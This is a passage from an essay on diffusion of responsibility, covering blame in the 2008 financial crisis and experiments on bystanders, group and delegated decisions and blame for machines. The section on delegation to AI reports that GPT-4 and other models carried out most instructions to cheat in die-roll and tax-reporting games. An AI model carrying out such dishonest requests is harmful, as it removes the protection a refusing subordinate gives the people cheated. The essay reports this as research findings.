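Some buyers also paid the insurance company AIG to cover them if a security failed, through contracts called "credit default swaps". No rule required AIG to set money aside to pay claims. Early in 2006, after its staff became worried about sub-prime loans, AIG stopped selling most new swaps, but it kept about $79 billion of old ones. Senior managers did not know the contracts' terms, which obliged AIG to hand over cash as soon as the securities lost value. In September 2008 the government lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its bankruptcy, according to Dempsey and Sorell. Taxpayers eventually got their money back with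 a profit, but AIG's shareholders lost almost all of their investment.

Regulators were the last people who could have intervened. The Federal Reserve could have set lending standards for the whole country. Ed Gramlich, one of its governors, spoke publicly about problems in the mortgage market as early as 2000, as Sorell notes in *Responsibility in the Financial Crisis* (2018), but thought he could not persuade the rest of the board. Other agencies had a reason to be lenient. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and a lender that disliked its supervisor could often switch to another.

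### What pooling does to risk

Whether the bank and the rating agency were careless depends largely on the arithmetic of pooling loans. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with two loans of $1, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do.

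If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The junior claim pays only if both loans survive, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so it fails 19% of the time. Adding loans makes the most senior claim safer. With three loans and three claims, it fails only 0.1% of the time.

Junior claims are harder to sell, so banks pooled them again in securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose the bank pools the junior claims from two pairs of loans and issues a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims fail. If all four loans are independent, the new claim fails with probability 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. It consists entirely of the riskier halves of the original pools, yet it looks much safer than any single loan.

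| Claim | Fails if | All loans independent | All loans default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | The loan defaults | 10% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two loans | Both default | 1% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two loans | Either defaults | 19% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | At least one loan in each pair defaults | 3.6% | 10% |

All of this safety disappears if the loans default together. Pooling does not change the expected loss on the two loans, which is 20 cents. If the loans are independent, the junior investor expects to lose 19 cents and the senior investor 1 cent, but if they default together, each expects to lose 10 cents. Underestimating the correlation therefore hurts senior investors, who paid extra for safety. Even a modest error matters, because the chance that both loans default is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between defaults. A correlation of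 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 2.8%.

Re-pooling also magnifies errors in assumptions about the loans. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. They combined the middle-ranking claims from all 40 pools and divided the result into new claims, of which even the middle one qualified for a triple-A rating. If the true chance of default was 7.5%, that claim deserved only the lowest investment-grade rating, and at 10% it lost half its expected payoff. They did not fit these figures to any particular market, so the simulation shows how fragile such ratings were but does not predict the actual losses. But sub-prime lending was too new for there to be good data on defaults, and the pools often combined loans from the same regions and years, which made the loans more likely to fail together.

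### How every step could look sound

Each party had a defence that was true but incomplete. The broker had followed the lender's rules. The lender had found a willing buyer for the loan, and the bank had obtained a triple-A rating. The rating agency had a model based on decades of house prices, the investor had bought only what the agency approved, and AIG had never had to pay a large claim of this kind. Regulators saw profitable banks that seemed to have sold their riskiest loans.

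All these defences depended on house prices not falling across the whole country at once, just as the inspectors all relied on one gauge. Knowledge about individual borrowers was also lost along the chain. The broker could tell a good borrower from a bad one, but the buyer of a CDO saw only a statistical summary of thousands of borrowers.

That seems to support the claim that contributors know less in a wide system, but some of the ignorance could easily have been avoided. In March 2007, staff at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked the rating agency Fitch what its model assumed about house prices. Fitch's analysts said that it assumed steady growth, and that if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach securities with the highest ratings. Any large buyer could have asked the same question years earlier. Unsophisticated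 investors had some excuse for not thinking of it, but a bank with billions of dollars at stake did not.

Others in the industry knew about the risks without having to ask. In one exchange that American regulators found, an analyst at a rating agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. Some professional investors had openly stopped buying. At a conference the Commission describes, one said his firm would not damage its reputation to earn fees, and an executive at a competing firm called giving up profitable deals for moral reasons "a cop-out". Two of the competing firm's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments.

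### The Commission and its dissenters

The Commission split six to four along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable and came from "human action and inaction". They held that a crisis of this size could not be the work of a few bad actors, but they did not blame everyone, because many firms and individuals had stayed out of the excesses. They placed special responsibility on chief executives of the failed companies and on public officials charged with protecting the financial system, all of whom had sought and accepted positions of responsibility. This reasoning is close to Thompson's view that an official's duty to know makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

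*Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a dissent by three of the four Republican appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas), argues that the majority listed everything that went wrong without showing what mattered. The dissenters list ten causes, starting with large inflows of cheap capital from China and oil-producing countries. Their best argument is that Spain, Britain, Ireland and Australia had housing bubbles too, some with very different mortgage systems, and that large banks failed across Europe under different regulators. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan's trust in markets to regulate themselves therefore can't explain why regulators failed in Germany.

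The comparison is strong evidence against any explanation that relies only on American policy, though many German banks failed because they had bought American mortgages, so they are not fully independent cases. It is much weaker evidence about blame. If banks in ten countries made the same reckless bet, something they had in common helps to explain it, but each bank's managers could still have declined the bet. The three dissenters also fault some managers for knowingly concentrating their firms' money in housing, and many borrowers for failing in their responsibility to understand their loans.

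The remaining dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. He argued that the government had pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, into backing so many risky loans that a collapse became inevitable. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complains that the majority produced a narrative instead of an account of what caused the crisis.

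The majority had evidence against Wallison. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 6.2% of those whose loans Fannie or Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those whose loans private firms had turned into securities. The two companies had also followed private lenders into the riskiest lending, mainly to regain market share. But Wallison's theory is as much about human choices as the majority's. He defines the system as Congress and the housing department, while the majority defines it as Wall Street and the Federal Reserve, and each side blames people within the system it has defined.

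### Accident or choice?

A similar dispute divided sociologists in *Markets on Trial*, a 2010 collection of essays on the crisis. Donald Palmer and Michael Maher applied normal accident theory. They argued that a component failed when more borrowers defaulted than expected, and that the failure spread in ways few people could foresee or stop because the securities were so complex and the firms so tightly linked by short-term debt. Perrow replied in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010) that his theory did not fit. He argued that financial elites changed the rules and promoted free-market ideology for their own benefit, fully aware that this could harm their firms, clients and the public. In his view, complexity only made the deception easier and the damage wider.

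Perrow argues that powerful people chose many of the conditions that made the crisis possible, and that they knew the system could collapse. The first claim is certainly true, and the evidence for it is much better than for the second. In 2000, for example, Congress barred regulators from supervising the kind of contracts that later ruined AIG, and the industry had lobbied for such freedom. But people can choose a risky system without knowing that it could collapse, and Perrow describes his evidence as anecdotal.

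In a study published in 2014, the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested what people on Wall Street believed by looking up the home purchases of about 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. If these managers had known about the bubble, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying. They did neither, and some groups of them bought more than lawyers and share analysts did. This suggests that many insiders believed what they told their customers. However, the study covers middle managers, while Perrow's accusation concerns the people above them.

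The banks' own losses also suggest that they did not foresee the collapse, since a firm that did would hardly have kept tens of billions of dollars in mortgage securities. Executives' pay complicates this argument, because executives could profit even if their firms failed. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk and his colleagues calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When both firms collapsed in 2008, these executives lost large fortunes on the shares they still held, but they had already taken out enough to make the risk worthwhile.

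Palmer and Maher do not claim that everyone was innocent, and in a companion article they argue that complex systems can draw people into wrongdoing gradually, without their intending or even noticing it. That describes the trader who relied on a flawed model better than it describes Countrywide's executives, who had put the danger in writing. Both readings can hold if they apply to different people. Palmer and Maher may well be right about how the losses spread from mortgages to the whole financial system, which very few people foresaw. But an executive can deserve blame for selling loans he expected to fail even if he never imagined that the damage would reach the world economy.

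### Blaming particular executives

Sorell argues that some individuals' actions mattered in the crisis, despite its size and complexity. He looks for people who had wide freedom to make decisions, had been in their positions long enough to understand the risks, and, over the objections of others, backed policies that failed. Richard Fuld, who led Lehman Brothers for many years, fits this description. He supported heavy investment in property, kept a president whose management many insiders openly doubted, and treated critics of the bank's accounts as a threat to its share price. Sorell adds that the head of a bank whose failure could bring down others holds something close to a public office, and owes a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

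Sorell seriously blames relatively few people, fewer than the magazines that published lists of culprits. He would leave out Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because heading an agency does not make someone personally responsible for its failures. He would also leave out American consumers as a group. He does think that people who took on loans they knew they could never repay were blameworthy, but losing their homes has already punished them more than the crisis punished most bankers.

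Sorell's case against Sanford Weill of Citigroup is weaker. Weill campaigned for the 1999 repeal of the Glass–Steagall rules, which had separated ordinary banking from trading in securities, and he hung a plaque in his office calling himself their "shatterer". But the three dissenting commissioners did not consider the repeal a significant cause of the crisis, and Bear Stearns and Lehman, which had never been ordinary banks, did not need it to trade in securities. If the commissioners are right, Weill may still deserve blame for campaigning to change the law to suit his company, but hardly for the crash. Sorell also gives too much weight to whether a leader "personified" his firm. By that test, Stan O'Neal belongs less clearly on the list because he led Merrill Lynch for a shorter time. But O'Neal began the firm's policy of borrowing heavily to invest in mortgage securities, and blame depends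 more on control and knowledge than on fame or length of service.

### Settlements and convictions

Companies paid large settlements. JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 to settle claims about its mortgage securities. Citigroup agreed to pay $7 billion and Bank of America $16.65 billion in 2014, and Deutsche Bank $7.2 billion in 2017. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion and Moody's $864 million. When UBS settled the last of these cases in August 2023, the Justice Department put its total at more than $36 billion in civil penalties. Part of the larger settlements was help for borrowers instead of cash. Shareholders bore the cost, and many of them had bought their shares after the events.

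Very few individuals appeared in court. Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse, pleaded guilty to hiding losses on mortgage securities and received 30 months in prison in 2013. He was the only senior Wall Street banker an American court imprisoned over the crisis. The judge described his crime as a small part of an "evil climate" at his bank and many others. That climate explains why he was tempted, but it did not excuse him, because he had personally falsified the figures.

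Fabrice Tourre was a 28-year-old vice-president at Goldman Sachs when he helped sell a CDO called Abacus. He did not tell investors that a hedge fund betting against the security had helped choose what went into it. One buyer, the German bank IKB, lost almost all of its $150 million investment. Goldman settled with the SEC for $550 million in 2010. None of Tourre's superiors stood trial, but a civil jury found him liable in 2013, and the judge ordered him to pay more than $825,000.

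The largest judgment against a lender was reversed in full on appeal. In 2013 a civil jury found Countrywide, its owner Bank of America and a manager, Rebecca Mairone, liable for fraud over a programme that had removed checks on loans to speed up lending. The judge imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone. In 2016 the appeal court held that the government had shown at most that Countrywide knowingly broke its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which is not fraud unless the company already meant to deceive them when it signed.

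Countrywide's former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, agreed in 2010 to pay $67.5 million to settle a civil case with the SEC, without admitting wrongdoing, and Countrywide's new owner covered $20 million of it. Prosecutors had more success against small banks. By 2016, the special inspector general for the bank bailout had counted 35 bankers sentenced to prison, most of them from small or regional banks. As with corporate manslaughter in Britain, convictions were concentrated in cases where the person in charge had personally committed the wrongdoing.

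### Rakoff's explanation

Jed Rakoff, the federal judge who had presided over the Countrywide trial, thought prosecutors had chosen not to charge executives. In a January 2014 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he rejected the Justice Department's reasons for not charging them, though he took no position on whether they had committed fraud. The department said intent was hard to prove at the top of a large company. Rakoff answered that the law already covers "wilful blindness", in which someone suspects a crime and deliberately avoids confirming it. The department also said the buyers were sophisticated investors who should have looked after themselves. But in a criminal fraud case, prosecutors don't have to prove that the victim relied on the lie.

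He offered three explanations of his own. After the attacks of 2001, the FBI had moved many agents from fraud to terrorism, leaving about 120 to review more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud. The government had itself encouraged easy lending, which may have made prosecutors hesitate. And over 30 years, prosecutors had come to prefer settlements with companies, which are quicker and safer than trials of individuals.

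Rakoff compared this record with the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of American lenders failed. Regulators and special task forces sent prosecutors more than 1,000 cases, and courts convicted more than 800 people. Iceland is a more recent comparison. After its three main banks collapsed in 2008, the government appointed a special prosecutor, whose office grew from a handful of people to about 100. By one Icelandic count in 2018, courts had convicted 36 people and sentenced them to a total of 96 years in prison. Those convicted included the chief executive and chairman of Kaupthing, the country's largest bank.

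The savings-and-loan and Icelandic cases also differed from the sub-prime crisis in other ways. Many savings-and-loan executives owned or controlled the lenders they looted, so their crimes resembled ordinary theft. Iceland's courts convicted bankers mostly of manipulating share prices and of abusing their position at the bank, a broad offence, rather than of selling bad mortgages. In September 2008, for example, Kaupthing announced that a Qatari sheikh had bought 5% of its shares, but did not reveal that it had lent the money for the purchase. Its executives had arranged a single deal that a court could examine. American prosecutors who tried a similar approach did not always succeed. In 2009 a jury acquitted two managers of Bear Stearns hedge funds who had reassured investors while expressing serious doubts in private.

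But there is good evidence that prosecutors did not try very hard. In March 2014 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's criminal division had ranked mortgage fraud as its lowest priority while the department publicly called it a high one. Notes of an October 2010 meeting of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) list referrals to the Justice Department on the agenda. When the government later released the Commission's records, Senator Elizabeth Warren counted nine individuals among those referrals and found that prosecutors had charged none of them. JPMorgan also accepted in its 2013 settlement that its employees had, in some cases, knowingly let through loans that broke the rules.

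On balance, Rakoff's explanation accounts for much of the gap, though it probably understates the effect of diffusion. No one person caused the crisis, so prosecutors could not have charged anyone with causing it, but they could have charged particular people with lying about particular loans, as Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly suggests. Diffusion made these cases slower and riskier to prepare, and prosecutors had good reasons to avoid them because they had few agents and could seek billion-dollar settlements instead. The reversal of Rakoff's own Countrywide judgment shows that some of the cases would have failed on the law. It is impossible to say how many would have succeeded, since the evidence in the cases that prosecutors dropped remains mostly secret.

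### Naming the responsible person in advance

British regulators achieved even less. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority concluded that the managers of the Royal Bank of Scotland had made poor decisions, but that it could not punish them because the decisions were within the bounds of reason given what they knew. It fined only one executive over the failure of another large bank, HBOS. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had hidden behind an "accountability firewall" by claiming not to know what their staff were doing or by pointing to decisions made by committees.

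Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of his or her responsibilities and draw up a map showing that the important responsibilities all belong to somebody. Regulators approve the managers before they start. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime closely resembles Thompson's proposal to give named people a precisely defined duty, and it removes the argument over whose job something was.

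The regime makes managers liable for what goes wrong under them only if regulators prove that they did not act reasonably. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had, but the government dropped this before the regime started. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, covers a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. This offence would have been hard to use against anyone who sincerely trusted triple-A ratings.

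Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a decision to ban him from senior posts for letting Barclays mislead the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned his own conduct, and regulators could probably have punished it without a map of responsibilities.

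A computer failure provides a better test of the regime. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. A sister company had built the system with the help of dozens of subcontractors, so many people could have been blamed. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He was responsible for overseeing the supplier, and he had accepted its assurance that it was ready without making sure that the bank checked it. Investors who accepted a triple-A rating without checking what it was based on had made much the same mistake, but nobody had named them in advance as responsible for checking.

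A small number of fines may mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find the cases too difficult. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms that answered a survey said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though they were answering their own supervisor. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by requiring fewer approvals before managers take up their posts. They proposed to keep the statements of responsibilities, which do most to stop managers from later claiming that a task was someone else's.

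## Experiments on shared and delegated decisions

Researchers can use experiments to see how people's conduct changes when others are involved, whereas they can't tell from court records whether a banker who hid behind a committee would have behaved better alone. Psychologists often find that people take less responsibility when others share a task or decision, which they call "diffusion of responsibility".

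"Taking less responsibility" can mean that people feel less responsible or that they behave worse. Some experiments instead measure how much blame observers assign to the participants. None of these measures culpability. If people steal more readily when seven others might steal too, that is no reason to think that each thief deserves less blame.

### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments without helping her or calling the police. The psychologists Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins concluded in 2007 that the evidence does not support this story, but it prompted the experiment in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Darley and Latané suspected that witnesses hold back because they know others are watching, not because they don't care. They put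 students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student heard a young man mention that he was prone to seizures and later heard him choke and beg for help. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

The main comparison involved 52 women. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after the seizure began. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

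The victim's chance of getting help fell much less. If five listeners each act independently with probability 0.31, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for a lone listener. The main harm to the victim was delay. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had no chance.

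The experiment measured behaviour and provides less evidence about feelings. Students who believed that others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected what they did, but the results show that it had. Many of those who had not gone for help had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. One of Darley and Latané's explanations is that each student could assume somebody else had already acted. A student who reasonably believed this would be less culpable, because she knew less about the risk. The experiment cannot distinguish such students from those who merely hoped to leave the task to others and would not have this excuse.

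In 2017, Frederike Beyer and colleagues measured feelings of control more directly. Participants took actions that led to larger or smaller losses, and reported less control over the results when another player could have acted instead. They felt this way even though they had no less control and it was always obvious who had caused each result.

Later studies mostly confirm the effect on behaviour, though it is smaller than the original figures suggest. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them faster. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the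 Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts. This was more likely when more bystanders were present, which can happen even if each person in a larger crowd is less likely to help.

### When one refusal may not be enough

Darley and Latané's students could at least be sure that going for help would bring help. In an organisation, someone who refuses to take part in a harmful project often cannot be sure of preventing anything. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied such choices with 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. Each could either take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. (These were surplus laboratory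 mice that would otherwise have been gassed anyway, as participants learned only afterwards.)

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in the groups, a difference of about 13 percentage points. No group spared its mice, which makes the effect of being in a group on people's behavior look larger than it was. Even if group members had been only as willing to kill as people deciding alone, a group would have spared its mice only if all eight members refused the money, which has a probability of 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. The rule that one selfish choice was enough to kill the mice therefore explains nearly all the extra deaths.

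Group members were much less willing to take the money if they thought everyone else might refuse. But about 18% of those who were certain their refusal would achieve nothing refused anyway.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. In a group, one selfish choice cancelled the group's donation of €120. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups. When the groups chose again after learning that their donations had failed, the share taking the money rose to 70.8%, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

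Another 240 people made the charity decision one after another in groups of eight, knowing what earlier members had done. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. While the donation could still go through, only about 32% did in the first round, no more than among people deciding alone. All the groups were the same size, so the difference seems to have come from whether a person's own choice could still affect the donation.

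In a 2023 study, the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people used the excuse that someone else would commit a selfish act anyway only when no clear social norm condemned the act. This suggests that a profession with firm standards could resist diffusion of responsibility better than one without them, though a laboratory norm is only a rough stand-in for a professional code.

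Someone can also believe the excuse without being excused by it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to conceal the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

### Handing the decision to someone else

People can also share responsibility by passing a decision to another person. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how this changes the punishment each person receives. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first and second players 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each, or hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then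 give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

The main version had 144 participants. In another version, with 132, the first player could hand the choice to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player | Both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
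| Second player chose it after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| First player chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die picked it after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

By delegating to another person, the first player avoided about 70% of the punishment. The total hardly changed, so that punishment shifted to the second player. When the die picked the unfair split, the first player still received most of the punishment, and the total fell because nobody could take points from the die.

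Some of this leniency was reasonable. When given the decision, second players chose the fair split 60% of the time, so delegating was less harmful on average than choosing the unfair split directly. But the first player could have avoided the risk by choosing the fair split, so delegating put the receivers' money at risk for no good reason.

Many first players seem to have delegated to avoid punishment. Only 17% delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when receivers could. Delegating earned them 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Bartling and Fischbacher also had 96 people play ten rounds. Receivers still punished mainly the second player, and first players delegated more often in the last five rounds (66%) than in the first five (53%). This supports Davies's suspicion that some organisations set up accountability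 sinks on purpose.

Observers may punish even a person who had no real choice. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the first player delegate to someone who could choose only between two unfair splits. First players who delegated received less punishment than those who made the selfish choice themselves, and the intermediary received more. Since culpability requires control, the experiment is good evidence that blame for an unfair outcome can shift to someone who does not deserve it.

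Shifting blame can also backfire. *Shifting Blame? (2018)* found that receivers punished more when people made a decision themselves but sent someone else to announce it. The spokespersons were more likely than the decision-makers to express regret instead of giving reasons, and receivers seem to have taken this as an attempt to shift blame.

### Vague orders to a machine

People can find it easier to give a dishonest order when a machine will carry it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, which gave them a reason to overreport. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

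- Some wrote explicit rules, stating what number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Some chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine on, which were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest.
- Some set a goal on a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Of the participants who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

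The figure for the dial depends partly on how honesty is defined. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting, so someone who set the dial one notch away from it counted as a partial cheat. But the same pattern appeared when they compared the numbers that participants reported or asked for, so the definition alone does not explain it.

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more with a vague instruction because they can benefit without telling the machine to lie. They may still be just as culpable. When the researchers showed the training examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted what the machine would do. So somebody who picks the dishonest examples probably knows the machine will cheat, even though they never told it to. An executive who sets a sales target that staff can meet only by cheating may be in the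 same position.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. This suggests that vagueness mattered more than whether the agent was a machine.

Human agents, however, carried out far fewer of the requests to cheat than the language model GPT-4 did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that humans carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game, although they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, humans carried out 26% and GPT-4 61%. A subordinate who refuses an order protects others from it, and an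 organisation loses that protection if it replaces the subordinate with a machine that obeys.

The most effective safeguard was a note in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. General appeals to ethics worked less well. Köbis and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

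### How observers divide blame

Observers consider more than the number of people involved when they divide blame. In *Spreading the Blame* (2010), the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had people play a counting game in a team with three computer players. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the team's win or loss. The rule for combining individual answers into a team result differed between groups of participants. The ratings depended on the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted them better than the other models tested. Participants therefore paid attention to how much difference a player's error could have made. In later work with Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that judgments also depended on how important a player's task seemed before anyone acted.

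*Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four*, a 2011 paper by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, reports that when people judged the members of a pair, the percentages of responsibility they assigned tended to add up to 100. For larger groups, the total exceeded 100. People therefore do not consistently treat responsibility as a fixed sum. They seem to stop doing so in larger groups, where the argument that each person in a wide system bears little blame most needs the sum to be fixed.

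In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published an early study of how people assign blame in hypothetical crashes where a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automated cars. However, the participants judged short descriptions, and most had probably never used an automated car.

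More recent work has moved from cars to AI advisers. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), participants could pay to punish real people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from either an AI system or a person. Participants considered the selfish person more responsible when the advice had come from AI, but did not punish that person any more. The content of the advice did affect how much they punished.

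### Is it wrong to blame the machine?

Some researchers fear that powerful people will use machines to avoid blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) asked participants to solve logic puzzles and then decide whether their own performance or a substitute's would determine another person's pay. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm that the researchers had set to perform as well as the participants did. When the substitute did badly, the person who had delegated was punished less if the substitute was an algorithm. When the substitute did well, it made no difference whether it was a person or an algorithm.

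This seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, where first players who delegated to a die received more punishment than those who delegated to a person. The tasks may explain the difference, because the second player in Zurich could choose to be selfish and draw blame for it, while a substitute in the puzzle experiment could only make mistakes. Using a machine may therefore protect people better from blame for poor judgement than from blame for greed. Participants did not delegate to the algorithm more often than to a person, so they seem not to have expected this advantage.

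Companies may also receive less blame when they delegate decisions to algorithms. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. In 2024 Minjoo Joo found that people who saw an AI system as having a humanlike mind blamed the system more and the company behind it less. A company that promotes its system as a thinking colleague might therefore be blamed less when the system does harm.

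There is also a case for blaming the machine. People who refuse to consider blaming it may blame the nearest human instead, creating a moral crumple zone. In Awad's cases with a single error, people blamed whichever driver had made it, human or machine, so their judgements gave some information about what had gone wrong. If many users independently blame the same function of an automated car, engineers and regulators have a good reason to inspect that function.

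The two positions are compatible, because "the machine did it" can be an explanation or a verdict. Investigators can use the explanation to decide where to look, then ask who tested the machine and who decided to release it. The statement has no use as a verdict, because a machine can't pay compensation or lose a licence, and it does harm if it takes blame away from somebody who deserves it. Bigman's and Joo's results suggest that this often happens, at least when people react quickly to a written scenario, whereas a court has more time and can order the company to hand over its records.

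### Small stakes and groups of strangers

Most of these experiments involved little money. In the die game, someone who reported a six all ten times earned on average only about 25 cents more than someone who reported honestly. An executive deciding whether to sell bad mortgages could gain millions, and an engineer who objected to a launch could lose a career. Larger stakes might make people behave worse because they have more to gain, or better because they can see that the harm is serious. The stakes seemed higher in the seizure experiment, where a life appeared to be in danger, but 20 of 65 students said it had crossed their minds that the seizure might be fake.

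The groups were also very unlike organisations. Their members were mostly strangers who could not discuss the decision or change the rules, and Falk's participants could only take the money or refuse it. In a company, people can often pass on a warning, ask colleagues what they know or demand a vote, and they may deserve blame mainly for not doing so. An experiment without these options cannot show how much people would use them, or how much blame they would deserve for staying silent.

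The few experiments that repeated the decision give little sign that people in lasting groups learn to take more responsibility, although this remains possible. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first players learned to delegate more. In the charity experiment where people decided one after another, 43% of those who went first took the money in the first round, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, after most of them had seen their group's donation fail, 77% took it.

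## Incidents, court cases and interviews involving AI systems

Real incidents lack the controls of an experiment, but they involve lasting organisations and serious harm, and they leave a record of who was held accountable. The people who contributed to the harm, those whom victims or prosecutors pursued, and those who paid were often three different groups.

### A market crash and a test car

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. In September, American regulators reported that a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Each program worked roughly as its owner had designed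 it, but the reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

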